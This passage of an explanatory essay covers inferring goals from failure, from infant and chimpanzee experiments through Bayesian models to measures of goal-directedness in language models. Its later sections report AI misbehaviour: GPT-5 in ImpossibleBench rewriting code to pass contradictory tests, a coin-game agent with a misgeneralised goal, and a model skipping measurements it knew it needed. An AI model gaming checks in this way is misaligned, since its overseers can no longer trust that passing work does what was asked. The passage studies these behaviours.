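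These results weaken Meltzoff's conclusion but don't overturn it. Each group had only ten children, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The children behind the screen had also seen the finished result, unlike the children who saw failures, so the two groups may have reached the same answer in different ways. And someone who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds may look as though they are about to hang it there. Huang and colleagues also have difficulty explaining the result with the machine, which moved the dumbbell much as the person did. If the children had learned what to do from the movement alone, more than 10 per cent of those who watched the machine should have pulled the dumbbell apart.

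### Unwilling or unable

Other researchers kept the outcome the same and varied only the reason for it. Tanya Behne and colleagues (2005) studied how infants reacted when an adult didn't give them a toy. Sometimes she kept it to tease the infant or to play with it herself, and sometimes she tried to hand it over but dropped it. According to *Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), infants from nine months old were more impatient when the adult was unwilling to hand over the toy. They reached for it more and looked away from her more often.

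Call, Hare and colleagues had already tried this with twelve chimpanzees, using food, in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004). Tomasello, one of the researchers, describes the design in a later review, *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022). The unwilling experimenter stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. The researchers matched each of these behaviours with two similar-looking kinds of inability. For teasing, the unable experimenter either dropped the food on its way to the chimpanzee or tried to push it through a hole that was too small. The chimpanzee got no food in any of these cases.

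Overall, the chimpanzees did more to get the food, and left sooner, when the experimenter was unwilling to hand it over (teasing) than when the experimenter was unable to (a blocked hole or clumsiness). In the detailed comparisons that Völter and colleagues report, the chimpanzees begged and protested more when teased than when the hole was blocked, but not significantly more than when the experimenter was clumsy. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsiness, but not significantly sooner than after a blocked hole.

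Völter and colleagues ran two similar experiments with a total of 96 pet dogs. In the first, an experimenter sat behind a clear panel and offered the dog a piece of sausage through a hole. She then jerked it away, dropped it so that it rolled back to her, or pressed it against a cover over the hole. The dogs were more impatient when the experimenter teased them than when she was unable to give them the food, whether people scored the videos or software tracked the dogs' positions. But afterwards the dogs showed no measurable preference between an unwilling experimenter and an unable one.

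Teasing and fumbling look different, so an animal might have learnt that food someone jerks away seldom arrives, without any idea of what the person wants. Two experiments by David Buttelmann and colleagues, which Tomasello also describes, avoid this problem because the person makes the same movement in both conditions. In one, a person twirled a piece of metal on top of a box of food. Great apes tended to wait longer if they had previously seen the person open other boxes after fiddling with their latches.

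In the other experiment, the person stood up and turned towards a distant bucket that had contained food. Chimpanzees usually rushed to the bucket to get there first. But if a walkie-talkie in that direction had just sounded, they stayed where they were for longer, presumably because they thought the person was going to fetch the walkie-talkie. Since the person's movement was the same in both cases, the chimpanzees must have been using what had happened beforehand.

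### Bayes's rule and a walk cut short

Bayes's rule is a formula for combining background knowledge of this kind with the behaviour itself. If G and H are two possible goals and E is the behaviour an observer has seen, then

P(G | E) / P(H | E) = [P(G) / P(H)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | H)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning how much more probable G was than H before the behaviour began. The second is how much more likely the behaviour would be if G were the goal than if H were. Multiplying the two gives the odds after seeing the behaviour.

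Suppose Nadia lives in a town laid out in square blocks of 100 metres. From the corner of her street, the library is five blocks north and the swimming pool is five blocks east. A neighbour knows that she goes to the library four times as often as to the pool, so when she leaves the house the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the library.

The neighbour now needs to know how likely each step would be on the way to each place. A common assumption is that people usually take the shorter route but sometimes don't, so that

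P(a | G) is proportional to e^(−β × L(a, G))

Here a is a possible step, and L(a, G) is the length of the shortest route to G that begins with that step. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses shorter routes. Walking one block north when the pool is to the east adds 200 metres to the journey, because Nadia also has to come back. If β is 0.7 per 100 metres, she is e^1.4, or about 4, times as likely to go the right way as the wrong way. So at each corner, if we ignore the possibility that she turns back, she has about an 80 per cent chance of going the right way.

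| What the neighbour sees | Likelihood if she is going to the library | Likelihood if she is going to the pool | Odds, library to pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 4 to 1 |
| She walks to the corner, the only way out of her street | 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| She goes east | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 to 1 |
| She goes east again | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 to 4 |

Nadia's phone then rings, and she runs home because her kitchen is flooding. She has walked two blocks from the corner and reached neither place, but the neighbour can be 80 per cent confident that she was going to the pool. The phone call doesn't change the odds, because it would have been just as likely on the way to the library. If she had turned round for no apparent reason, that might have been evidence of another goal, such as getting a little exercise.

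The calculation does not depend on whether Nadia could have reached the pool. If the pool had closed for good that morning without her knowing, she could not have swum there, but the probability of each step she took would have been the same. So the goal that best explains an agent's behaviour may be one that the behaviour cannot promote.

### Plans that go wrong

The formula for Nadia's steps describes someone who knows the best route and occasionally departs from it at random. But many failures come from following a sensible-looking plan that turns out not to work. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) therefore models an agent as a planner with limited foresight. The agent works out part of a plan, carries it out, and then plans again from wherever it has ended up.

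A small puzzle illustrates the advantage. An agent has one key, which opens any lock but breaks after one use. A red gem lies behind two locked doors, one after the other. A blue gem lies behind a single locked door. A locked cupboard contains two more keys. To get the red gem, the agent should open the cupboard first. Instead it uses its key on the first door to the red gem, and can't get either gem.

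Suppose the observer thought at the start that both gems were equally likely to be the goal. If agents always know the best move and slip 2 per cent of the time into this particular mistake, the move has a probability of 0.02 whichever gem the agent wants. The observer learns nothing. Now suppose that half of all agents look only one door ahead. If such an agent wants the red gem, it will open that door 98 per cent of the time, because the door seems to lead to the gem. The probability of the move is then

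- 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.50 if the goal is the red gem
- 0.02 if the goal is the blue gem, since even a short-sighted agent can see which door leads to it.

The odds are now 25 to 1 in favour of the red gem, a probability of about 96 per cent. The mistake is informative because someone who wanted the red gem would be much more likely to make it.

A computer can't consider every plan an agent might have, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program keeps a limited number of guesses, each consisting of a goal and the beginning of a plan for reaching it. When the agent makes another move, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit the move and extends their plans only as far as necessary. It can infer goals from behaviour that includes backtracking and irreversible failure.

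Arwa Alanqary and colleagues (2021) later added two other sources of error. An agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, or make a movement it did not intend. They asked people to infer goals in a puzzle with gems behind locked doors and in a block-stacking task, and their model matched people's answers better than the alternatives they tested.

An observer can also infer some impossible goals when the agent has limited foresight. The manager who wants to give three employees two shifts each, with only five shifts to fill, cannot succeed. A model that measures each step by the remaining distance to the goal can't rank the steps, because the distance is infinite after all of them. But a planner who looks only a little way ahead would give Priya two shifts and Tom two, then find only one left for Sam. An observer who saw the manager reach this draft, rub it out and start again could reasonably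 infer that the goal was two shifts each. If the manager had only wanted to fill the five shifts, that draft would have been enough.

### What the observer has to assume

The neighbour considered only the library and the pool. Suppose she remembers that Nadia has a friend who lives next door to the pool, and that Nadia visits the friend as often as she swims. Walking two blocks east fits a visit to the friend as well as it fits a swim. The probability that Nadia is going to the pool therefore falls from 80 to about 44 per cent, even though she has walked no further. The friend's house is also at about 44 per cent, and the library is at about 11. Watching her walk further along the same street wouldn't show whether she was going to the pool or the friend's house, just as watching Scheffler's cat crouch for longer wouldn't show whether it was after a mouse.

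When two goals could explain the same failed action, an observer can sometimes tell them apart by changing the situation. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, showed 8-month-olds and 15-month-olds someone who tried and failed to open a box with a toy inside. The person might have wanted the toy or just wanted to open that box. The experimenters then swapped the toys between the boxes. One helper opened the original box, and another opened the box that now held the toy. The children judged the two helpers differently, which Woo connects with their developing understanding of means and ends.

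An observer may not consider the agent's actual goal. In a footnote, Meltzoff remarks that the adult in his experiment was not really trying to pull the dumbbell apart. The adult's goal was to appear to try and fail, and he attained it. The children had no reason to suspect this, and none of his movements would have revealed it.

The calculation also depends on what the agent believes. If the neighbour knows the pool has closed and assumes Nadia knows too, the neighbour will rule out the pool and decide that Nadia was taking an odd route to the library. This mistake is especially easy to make when a goal is out of reach, because the observer may know this when the agent does not.

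Assumptions about ability can matter just as much. If Nadia uses a wheelchair and the streets leading north from both corners have steps, she would go east to reach either place. Her going east then has a likelihood of 1 under both goals, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 in favour of the library. Chimpanzees raised by humans seem to allow for constraints of this kind. Tomasello reports that they copied a person who turned on a light with a foot, but not when the person's hands were full, presumably because the person would otherwise have used a hand.

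When an agent keeps failing, the observer has to decide how much of the behaviour to explain by its goal and how much by its lack of skill. A chess player who loses every game might be a poor player trying to win or a very good one trying to lose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer can't settle such questions from behaviour alone, even by preferring the simplest explanation. The observer also has to make an assumption that can't come from observation, for example that a player offered a large prize for winning will try to win.

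## Measuring goal-directedness in AI systems apart from success

When an AI system fails at a task, it may have lacked the ability or may hardly have been pursuing the task. As with the chess player who loses every game, the failure alone doesn't show which. Researchers can more easily measure how strongly the system's behaviour is directed at a given goal than find its goal from scratch. Three groups have recently tried to do this by comparing a system's behaviour with random choice, with the best it could do, or with its own internal picture of its surroundings.

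### Predicting choices better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, follow Dennett and measure how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict what it does. For a single choice, their score is

Score = max over β of E[log P(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where P(a | s) is proportional to e^(β × V(a, s))

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system takes, and n is the number of actions open to it. V(a, s) is how well the action serves the goal on average, and E means the average over the system's actual behaviour. The formula for P is like the one for Nadia's steps on her walk. It predicts random choice if β is zero, and that the system will always take the best action if β is very large. MacDermott and colleagues use whichever β predicts the behaviour best, so a clumsy system can still get a positive score. For a series of choices, we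 add up the amounts in the brackets, and V also accounts for later choices.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese at one end. It can tell which end, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone predicting at random would give each direction a probability of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. The best β gives the direction of the cheese a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm is

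0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and a mouse that goes either way at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. That would help with the chess player, since a weak player who is trying to win should still do better than someone moving at random. But the score would be the same whether the mouse runs the wrong way because it dislikes cheese or because its sense of direction is reversed.

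The score also depends on skill. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The agent scored 2.4 for the goal when it moved at random a tenth of the time, but only 0.2 when it did so half the time. We could describe the second agent as less interested in the goal, or as equally interested but worse at controlling its moves. In another test the agent always followed the best possible policy, and its score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the goal grew from one square to two. More ways of behaving would have succeeded with the larger goal, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it.

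### A chance of zero

This score handles some failures well. Suppose a trapdoor stops the mouse in 99 runs out of 100 after it has chosen a direction. The mouse now has a 1 per cent chance of eating if it goes towards the cheese and none if it goes the other way. The difference in V is a hundredth of what it was, but multiplying β by 100 gives exactly the same predictions, so the mouse still scores 0.19 although it almost never gets any cheese.

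If the trapdoor shuts every time, the score drops to 0. Both directions now have the same V, so the formula predicts each with a probability of 0.5, whatever β is. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the same holds for any system that can't affect whether a goal comes about. Every way of behaving serves the goal equally well, so assuming that the system is pursuing it predicts what the system does no better than chance. They regard this as a desirable property of the measure. But it means that a mouse with no chance of success scores 0 even if it behaves identically to a mouse with one chance in a million, which can get the maximum score. The result resembles the argument that no act can promote an impossible goal, and the measure would give Hobbes a score of 0 for trying to square the circle.

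We can get a positive score again by choosing a nearer target. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through some nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. In their words, an agent directed at next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". The trapped mouse can still move towards the smell of cheese, so if we measured how strongly it is directed at doing that, it would again score 0.19.

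But measuring the mouse against the nearer target may not show what it was after. If the cheese lies next to a warm pipe, the same movements also lead towards the warmth, just as crouching suited several goals of Scheffler's cat. A target can also be so near that the score is trivial. For example, a mouse that always turns left gets full marks for turning left. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it would not be very insightful to measure how strongly a large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, is directed at the text it writes.

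### The mouse without cheese and the stone that craves it

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to this way of measuring goals with several variations on the mouse. In one, there is no cheese in the grid. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering at random. In another, they replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its "random" behaviour and its best behaviour are the same. In a third, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

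They accept that the proof about goals a system can't affect may deal with the stone, because it gives the stone a score of 0. But they point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in these cases. A mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid and a mouse that sleeps in the middle both score 0, so the score can't show that either mouse lacks the goal. MacDermott and colleagues would agree, since they describe their score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence "does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness".

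This makes the measure consistent, but it misses an important difference between the two mice. If we watched them, we would have good reason to think only one was looking for something. The difference would show up if we put cheese in some of the grids and let the mice sniff it out, but that would only tell us how they behave in those grids. To use that behaviour as evidence about the empty grid, we have to assume a mouse has the same goal whether or not there is cheese.

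Rajcic and Søgaard think these problems are technical and could be fixed. They are more worried about how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. They also imagine two mice, each choosing its direction based on what the other will do. The score is based on simple cause-and-effect diagrams that can't represent this mutual dependence, and the methods that can represent it quickly need too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

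They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a researcher who chose different variables would get a different score. They suggest putting AI systems in realistic simulations and watching how persistent the systems are and how they respond to constraints, without first deciding what the systems' goals are.

The score depends on the researcher's choices, but that doesn't make it subjective. A train's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but there is a correct answer once we have chosen. The comparison is imperfect because we can convert one speed into the other, and we have no such rule for goals. We can fairly conclude that a score means little unless we know which goal, actions and environment the researcher had in mind. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that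 the measures are not fundamentally misguided if researchers make these assumptions clear.

### Comparing a model with what it could have done

In the grid with the cliff, an agent that often moved at random scored badly whether it was careless or incapable. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. The question is much like the one the chimpanzees faced when an experimenter was either unwilling or unable to give them food. The measure is

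GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, whose heights are between 5 and 10 centimetres. It isn't told the heights, but it can measure each block any number of times with an unreliable ruler. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The table gives invented results for two models.

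| | Model A, poor at measuring | Model B, good at measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Best its abilities allow | 16.2 cm | 17.2 cm |
| What it actually builds | 16.0 cm | 16.1 cm |
| GD | 1.0 / 1.2 = 0.83 | 1.1 / 2.2 = 0.50 |

Model B builds slightly taller towers but uses much less of its ability. Model A has the higher score even though its towers are further from the best possible height, which averages 17.5 centimetres.

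To estimate what a model's abilities allow, Everitt and colleagues test the model separately on each part of a task. For the two-block tower, they ask the model only to find the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

They used four main tasks. One was the two-block tower. In another, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them all into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes replaced its move with a random one or distracted it with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The last task combined these, so the model had to measure, plan and build. They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o;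 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score for goal-directedness. No model performed the planning and building task perfectly, but these two still scored very highly on it because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed.

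Everitt and colleagues tested whether the Gemini models simply get worse as a conversation gets longer. They led the models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once, so length didn't fully explain their weaker results on whole tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash also built better two-block towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

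These results depend on the assumption that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it were just as careless when measuring a single block, the researchers would underestimate its ability and its ratio would be too high. The ratio also covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers often train models to give short answers, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity as well as height. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who also weigh their goals against saving energy.

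The best models already scored near the top of the scale in 2025, and newer models have replaced all eight. The same tasks would probably barely distinguish between the newer ones.

### The tower that falls down

Everitt and colleagues also used a simpler test, in which a model had to stack 15 blocks into one tower. At a certain height the tower fell, and the program gave the model the option to stop or start again. In one run, wind knocked the tower down at 11 blocks. The model wrote that it was determined to finish, then rebuilt the tower and reached 15.

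Rebuilding the tower is close to what Braithwaite and Nagel meant by persistence. An observer can see it without estimating the model's abilities and before knowing whether the second tower will stand. Gemini models aside, the models that tended to rebuild also scored high on the main tasks. Two quite different tests therefore ranked the models in roughly the same order, which makes it more likely that they measure something real.

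Psychologists have a similar test for people. They give someone a set of letters to rearrange into a word and see how long the person keeps trying. Some sets can't form a word, but the test works just as well with those because it measures effort rather than success.

Persistence can be misleading, since a model may repeat an action because it is stuck. When Everitt and colleagues counted how many times models measured a single block, some of the weaker models kept repeating the same output in a loop. Giving up is also ambiguous, because the program explicitly gave the models the option to stop after the tower fell. A model that stopped might have had the goal of building the tower only as long as this was reasonably easy.

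### When ability makes no difference

The ratio breaks down when a system's abilities give it no advantage over chance. Suppose we give the manager 1 point for a rota that meets both requirements and 0 for anything else. The manager scores 0, random choice scores 0, and the best the manager could do is also 0, so the ratio is

(0 − 0) / (0 − 0)

which is undefined. The same happens to the man who has had three piano lessons, if only a complete performance of the Chopin study counts. The goal is possible for other people, but he can't do any better by trying than by hitting keys at random. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach might in theory deal with the stone, because it takes the stone's lack of ability into account. But the best the stone can do is what it does anyway, so its ratio is undefined too.

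An undefined ratio is less likely to mislead than a score of 0, because nobody will take it as evidence that the manager wasn't trying. A goal that is only just within reach is a bigger problem. If a model is able to raise the average height of its towers from 15.0 to 15.1 centimetres, and its towers average 15.05, its ratio is 0.5. Overestimating that average by a millimetre would change the ratio to 1.5.

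We could avoid the division by zero by giving credit for partial success, such as counting how many of the three employees get exactly two shifts. If someone hands out the five shifts at random, the average is about 1, and the best possible is 2. A manager who always drafts two shifts for Priya, two for Tom and one for Sam then has a ratio of (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1. But this measures how strongly the manager is directed at getting as many employees as possible to two shifts. Someone who only wanted to share five shifts as evenly as possible would produce the same draft and get the same score, so the ratio doesn't show that the manager wanted the complete rota.

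Everitt and colleagues left a run out of their analysis if the model hadn't finished after a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred. They did this only occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the larger ones, so the exclusions probably made little difference to the results. But a model could have pursued its goal diligently for a hundred steps without that run counting toward its score.

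### Moves that are right on the model's own map

A woman who searches the attic for a will that doesn't exist is acting sensibly if she believes it is there. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. When a model makes a wrong move, they examine whether the move would have been right if the world were as the model represents it.

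The study tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and inspect internally. The model received the full grid as text, with walls, open squares, its own position and a goal, and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like. The model attempted each of 300 grids ten times, and a run ended if it reached 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest route.

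About 87 per cent of the agent's steps were the best available, and it did worse on larger grids and in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent was responding to the goal's position rather than following a habit such as preferring to go right.

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict each square's contents from them. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls, but it usually placed the goal close to the right square, with an average error of less than two steps even on the largest grids.

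They could then judge each move against both the real grid and the decoded map. Suppose the goal is three squares above the model and one to the right, but the decoded map puts it three squares above and one to the left. A step to the left is wrong in the real grid but right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

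This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because even a map unrelated to the model would make perhaps a quarter to a half of the wrong moves look right. There are only four directions, and one or two of them usually lead towards the goal. The result for mazes isn't far above that chance level. Overall, 82.5 per cent of moves were right on the decoded map, which fitted the model's behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did. When a move was wrong on the map, it was usually right in the real grid.

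Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced a blurred picture of where the goal was to a single square. When they allowed several likely squares, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But the more squares are allowed, the more likely a move is to lead towards one of them.

Some of the model's wrong moves may have come from a second attraction that competed with the goal, rather than from a mistaken map. In one set of grids, the researchers added a useless key. The model still reached the goal in nearly 99 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learnt to associate keys with progress in games.

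### Whether the model uses the map

Even if the decoded map matches the model's moves, the model may not be using it, just as a taxi driver may take the route shown on a passenger's map without ever looking at the map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different. If the model was using that information, its move should have changed to suit the other grid.

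When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations at one layer at a time, the move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. It changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, which swaps so much information that the result is weak evidence about the map in particular. They therefore say they have not established a causal link between the internal map and the behaviour. The information may be spread across many layers, as they suggest, or the probe may have found information that plays little part in the choice of moves.

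Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. Before the model had begun to reason in words, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model therefore seems to have at least a rough plan before it moves. Such a probe could be useful when someone interrupts a system, because the activations may contain information about steps the system never took.

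Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and another network failed to identify the task from their internal settings. They argue that different networks can do the same thing in different ways, so there is no common sign of a goal to look for. This is a good reason not to expect a probe trained on one model to work on another. It is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who trained and used their probes on the same model.

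The method is promising for some goals that are out of reach. If walls surrounded the goal, no move in the real grid would be better than any other, but the model's map might leave out a wall and contain a route. Its moves could then be right given what it represented. Every grid in the experiment had a real route to the goal, so we don't know how well this would work. A grid with no goal would be harder, because the method always selects the square most likely to contain the goal, so it would find one even if the model represented none.

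No map can show a route to a strictly impossible goal. For the manager's rota, a probe would have to find the two requirements separately, and we would have to show that both guided the manager's drafts. That would be good evidence of an impossible goal, but we couldn't check it by asking which draft was a step along the right route, since there isn't one.

### Newer models

Arghal and colleagues briefly tried a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, on grids where fog hid the squares it hadn't yet seen. The model backtracked unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already found. They decided not to use these grids because they couldn't tell whether such behaviour came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

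Other researchers have scored pursuit and completion separately, so they can include tasks that nobody could complete. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, as agents that operate a computer. Thirty of the 90 tasks had contradictory or infeasible goals, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk that was far too small. The researchers used another language model to judge, from each agent's reasoning and actions, whether it had pursued the goal regardless and whether it had carried out what it intended. On these 30 tasks, the agents pursued the goal in 87.4 per cent of cases and carried out what they intended in 28.9 per cent. The figures were 96.6 and 36.6 per cent for GPT-5, and 70 and 33.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

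A judge of this kind can detect pursuit where the mouse's score would be 0 and the ratio of Everitt and colleagues would be undefined. In a sample of 48 runs, it agreed with human judges about 94 per cent of the time. But the researchers told it what each task was and what to look for, so it didn't have to work out the agent's goal, and it gave only yes or no verdicts. Some of the tasks also combined two conflicting goals, such as protecting confidential files by letting everyone read and change them. An agent that changes the permissions is following the instruction, but it isn't clear that it is trying to protect anything.

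An agent may also attempt an impossible task because it hasn't noticed that the task is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports 360 runs in which agents were given planning puzzles with no solution. The agents recognised this in only 32 of them. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer ones may do better. Like Hobbes, these agents mostly carried on as if the task could be done. Their attempts are therefore evidence that they were pursuing the goal, but not that they would have continued if they had known it was impossible.

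*Push Your Agent* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses tasks that are within reach. An agent has to keep working until a separate program confirms that it has produced a set number of valid and different items. Leading agents often managed 50 items but did much worse when the target was 100. At least some of those that stopped early may have lost count rather than given up, because on some of the tasks, simpler agents did much better when the software around them kept track of what they had already done. Without that result, the drop would suggest that the agents had lost interest, since producing the hundredth item should need much the same skills as producing the fiftieth.

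## What failed and interrupted AI runs show about goals

Levine remarks in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) that when a software agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Suppose the user wanted the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday and the agent booked one on Saturday. The agent may have been unable to work out which date was Friday, or it may have been able to but failed to check. It may have been looking for the lowest fare on any day. Or it may have had no settled aim, so that a second attempt would have produced a different mistake.

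A single wrong booking fits all four explanations. To separate them, we have to change something and let the agent try again.

| Explanation | What to try | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| It lacked the ability | Ask it only for Friday's date | It gets the date wrong |
| It did not use its ability | Ask it only for Friday's date, then repeat the booking and stress the day | It gets the date right, and books correctly more often |
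| It pursued something else | Make Thursday the cheapest day | It books Thursday |
| It pursued nothing consistently | Repeat the request many times | It books various wrong flights |

Everitt and colleagues' block-building tests worked this way, comparing what models built with what their separate abilities allowed. But more than one explanation can be right. For example, an agent that is bad at dates might also book a different wrong flight each time.

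### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers distinguished incapacity from a wrong goal using much simpler systems. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. An incapable agent would have died or got stuck. An agent trained with the coin randomly placed in just 2 per cent of levels went for it much more reliably.

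*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, gave a more general definition. A system has misgeneralised its goal if it has the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal. The behaviour may fit several other goals. In the coin game, for example, the level ended at a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to tell which, and the results favoured moving right.

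An argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests another test. Some systems plan with a model of how their actions affect the world. If such a system fails through incompetence, a more accurate model should help. If it has the wrong goal, a more accurate model may make the failure worse, because the system will plan more competently for that goal.

The contrast is less sharp for systems that choose their own intermediate targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that favour targets they cannot reach. Judging whether a target is reachable is itself an ability, and an agent that does it poorly may pursue the wrong target.

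### Tests that contradict the instructions

An impossible task can separate goals that normally go together, such as following instructions and passing tests. Programmers check code by running tests on it, and code that follows the instructions usually passes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two existing sets of coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong.

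In one version of each task, the researchers changed the expected answer in a single test. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On 349 tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of those with one changed answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On 103 shorter programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9 per cent of those with one changed answer.

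Passing the tests takes some skill, so a model that passes is not simply incapable. In one task, the tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrote code that made the value count as equal to any text, and such code seems to have no use except passing the tests. When the researchers hid the tests, the models almost never passed, so luck can explain only a few of the passes.

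We learn less about a model's goal when it fails the tests than when it passes, because a model that follows the instructions fails, and so does one that tries to get round the tests without success. Some passes are also unclear. Claude Opus 4.1 once explained that its code had to support older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

The models were in much the same position as the manager with the impossible rota. A manager who fills all five shifts but gives one employee only one shows us which requirement mattered more. Similarly, a model that passes the tests has given up following the instructions in order to pass.

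However, this priority was not fixed. GPT-5 passed 92 per cent of the short puzzles with contradictory tests when the instructions were loose and 1 per cent when they were strict. If it had a settled goal of passing tests, a few sentences should not have made so much difference. More likely, it inferred what would count as success partly from the wording. One of the looser versions included an instruction to pass all the tests, so a pass under that version wasn't clearly disobedient.

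### Systematic and random errors

A system with a wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, whereas a system with no consistent goal should fail in various ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, based a measure on this idea. They ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

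Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from run to run. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose a program has to pass ten tests. A steady model passes the same six in every run. An erratic model passes each of the ten in 60 per cent of its runs. Both fail 40 per cent of the tests overall.

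| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bias² | 0.4 × 1² = 0.40 | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 / 0.40 = 0 | 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6 |

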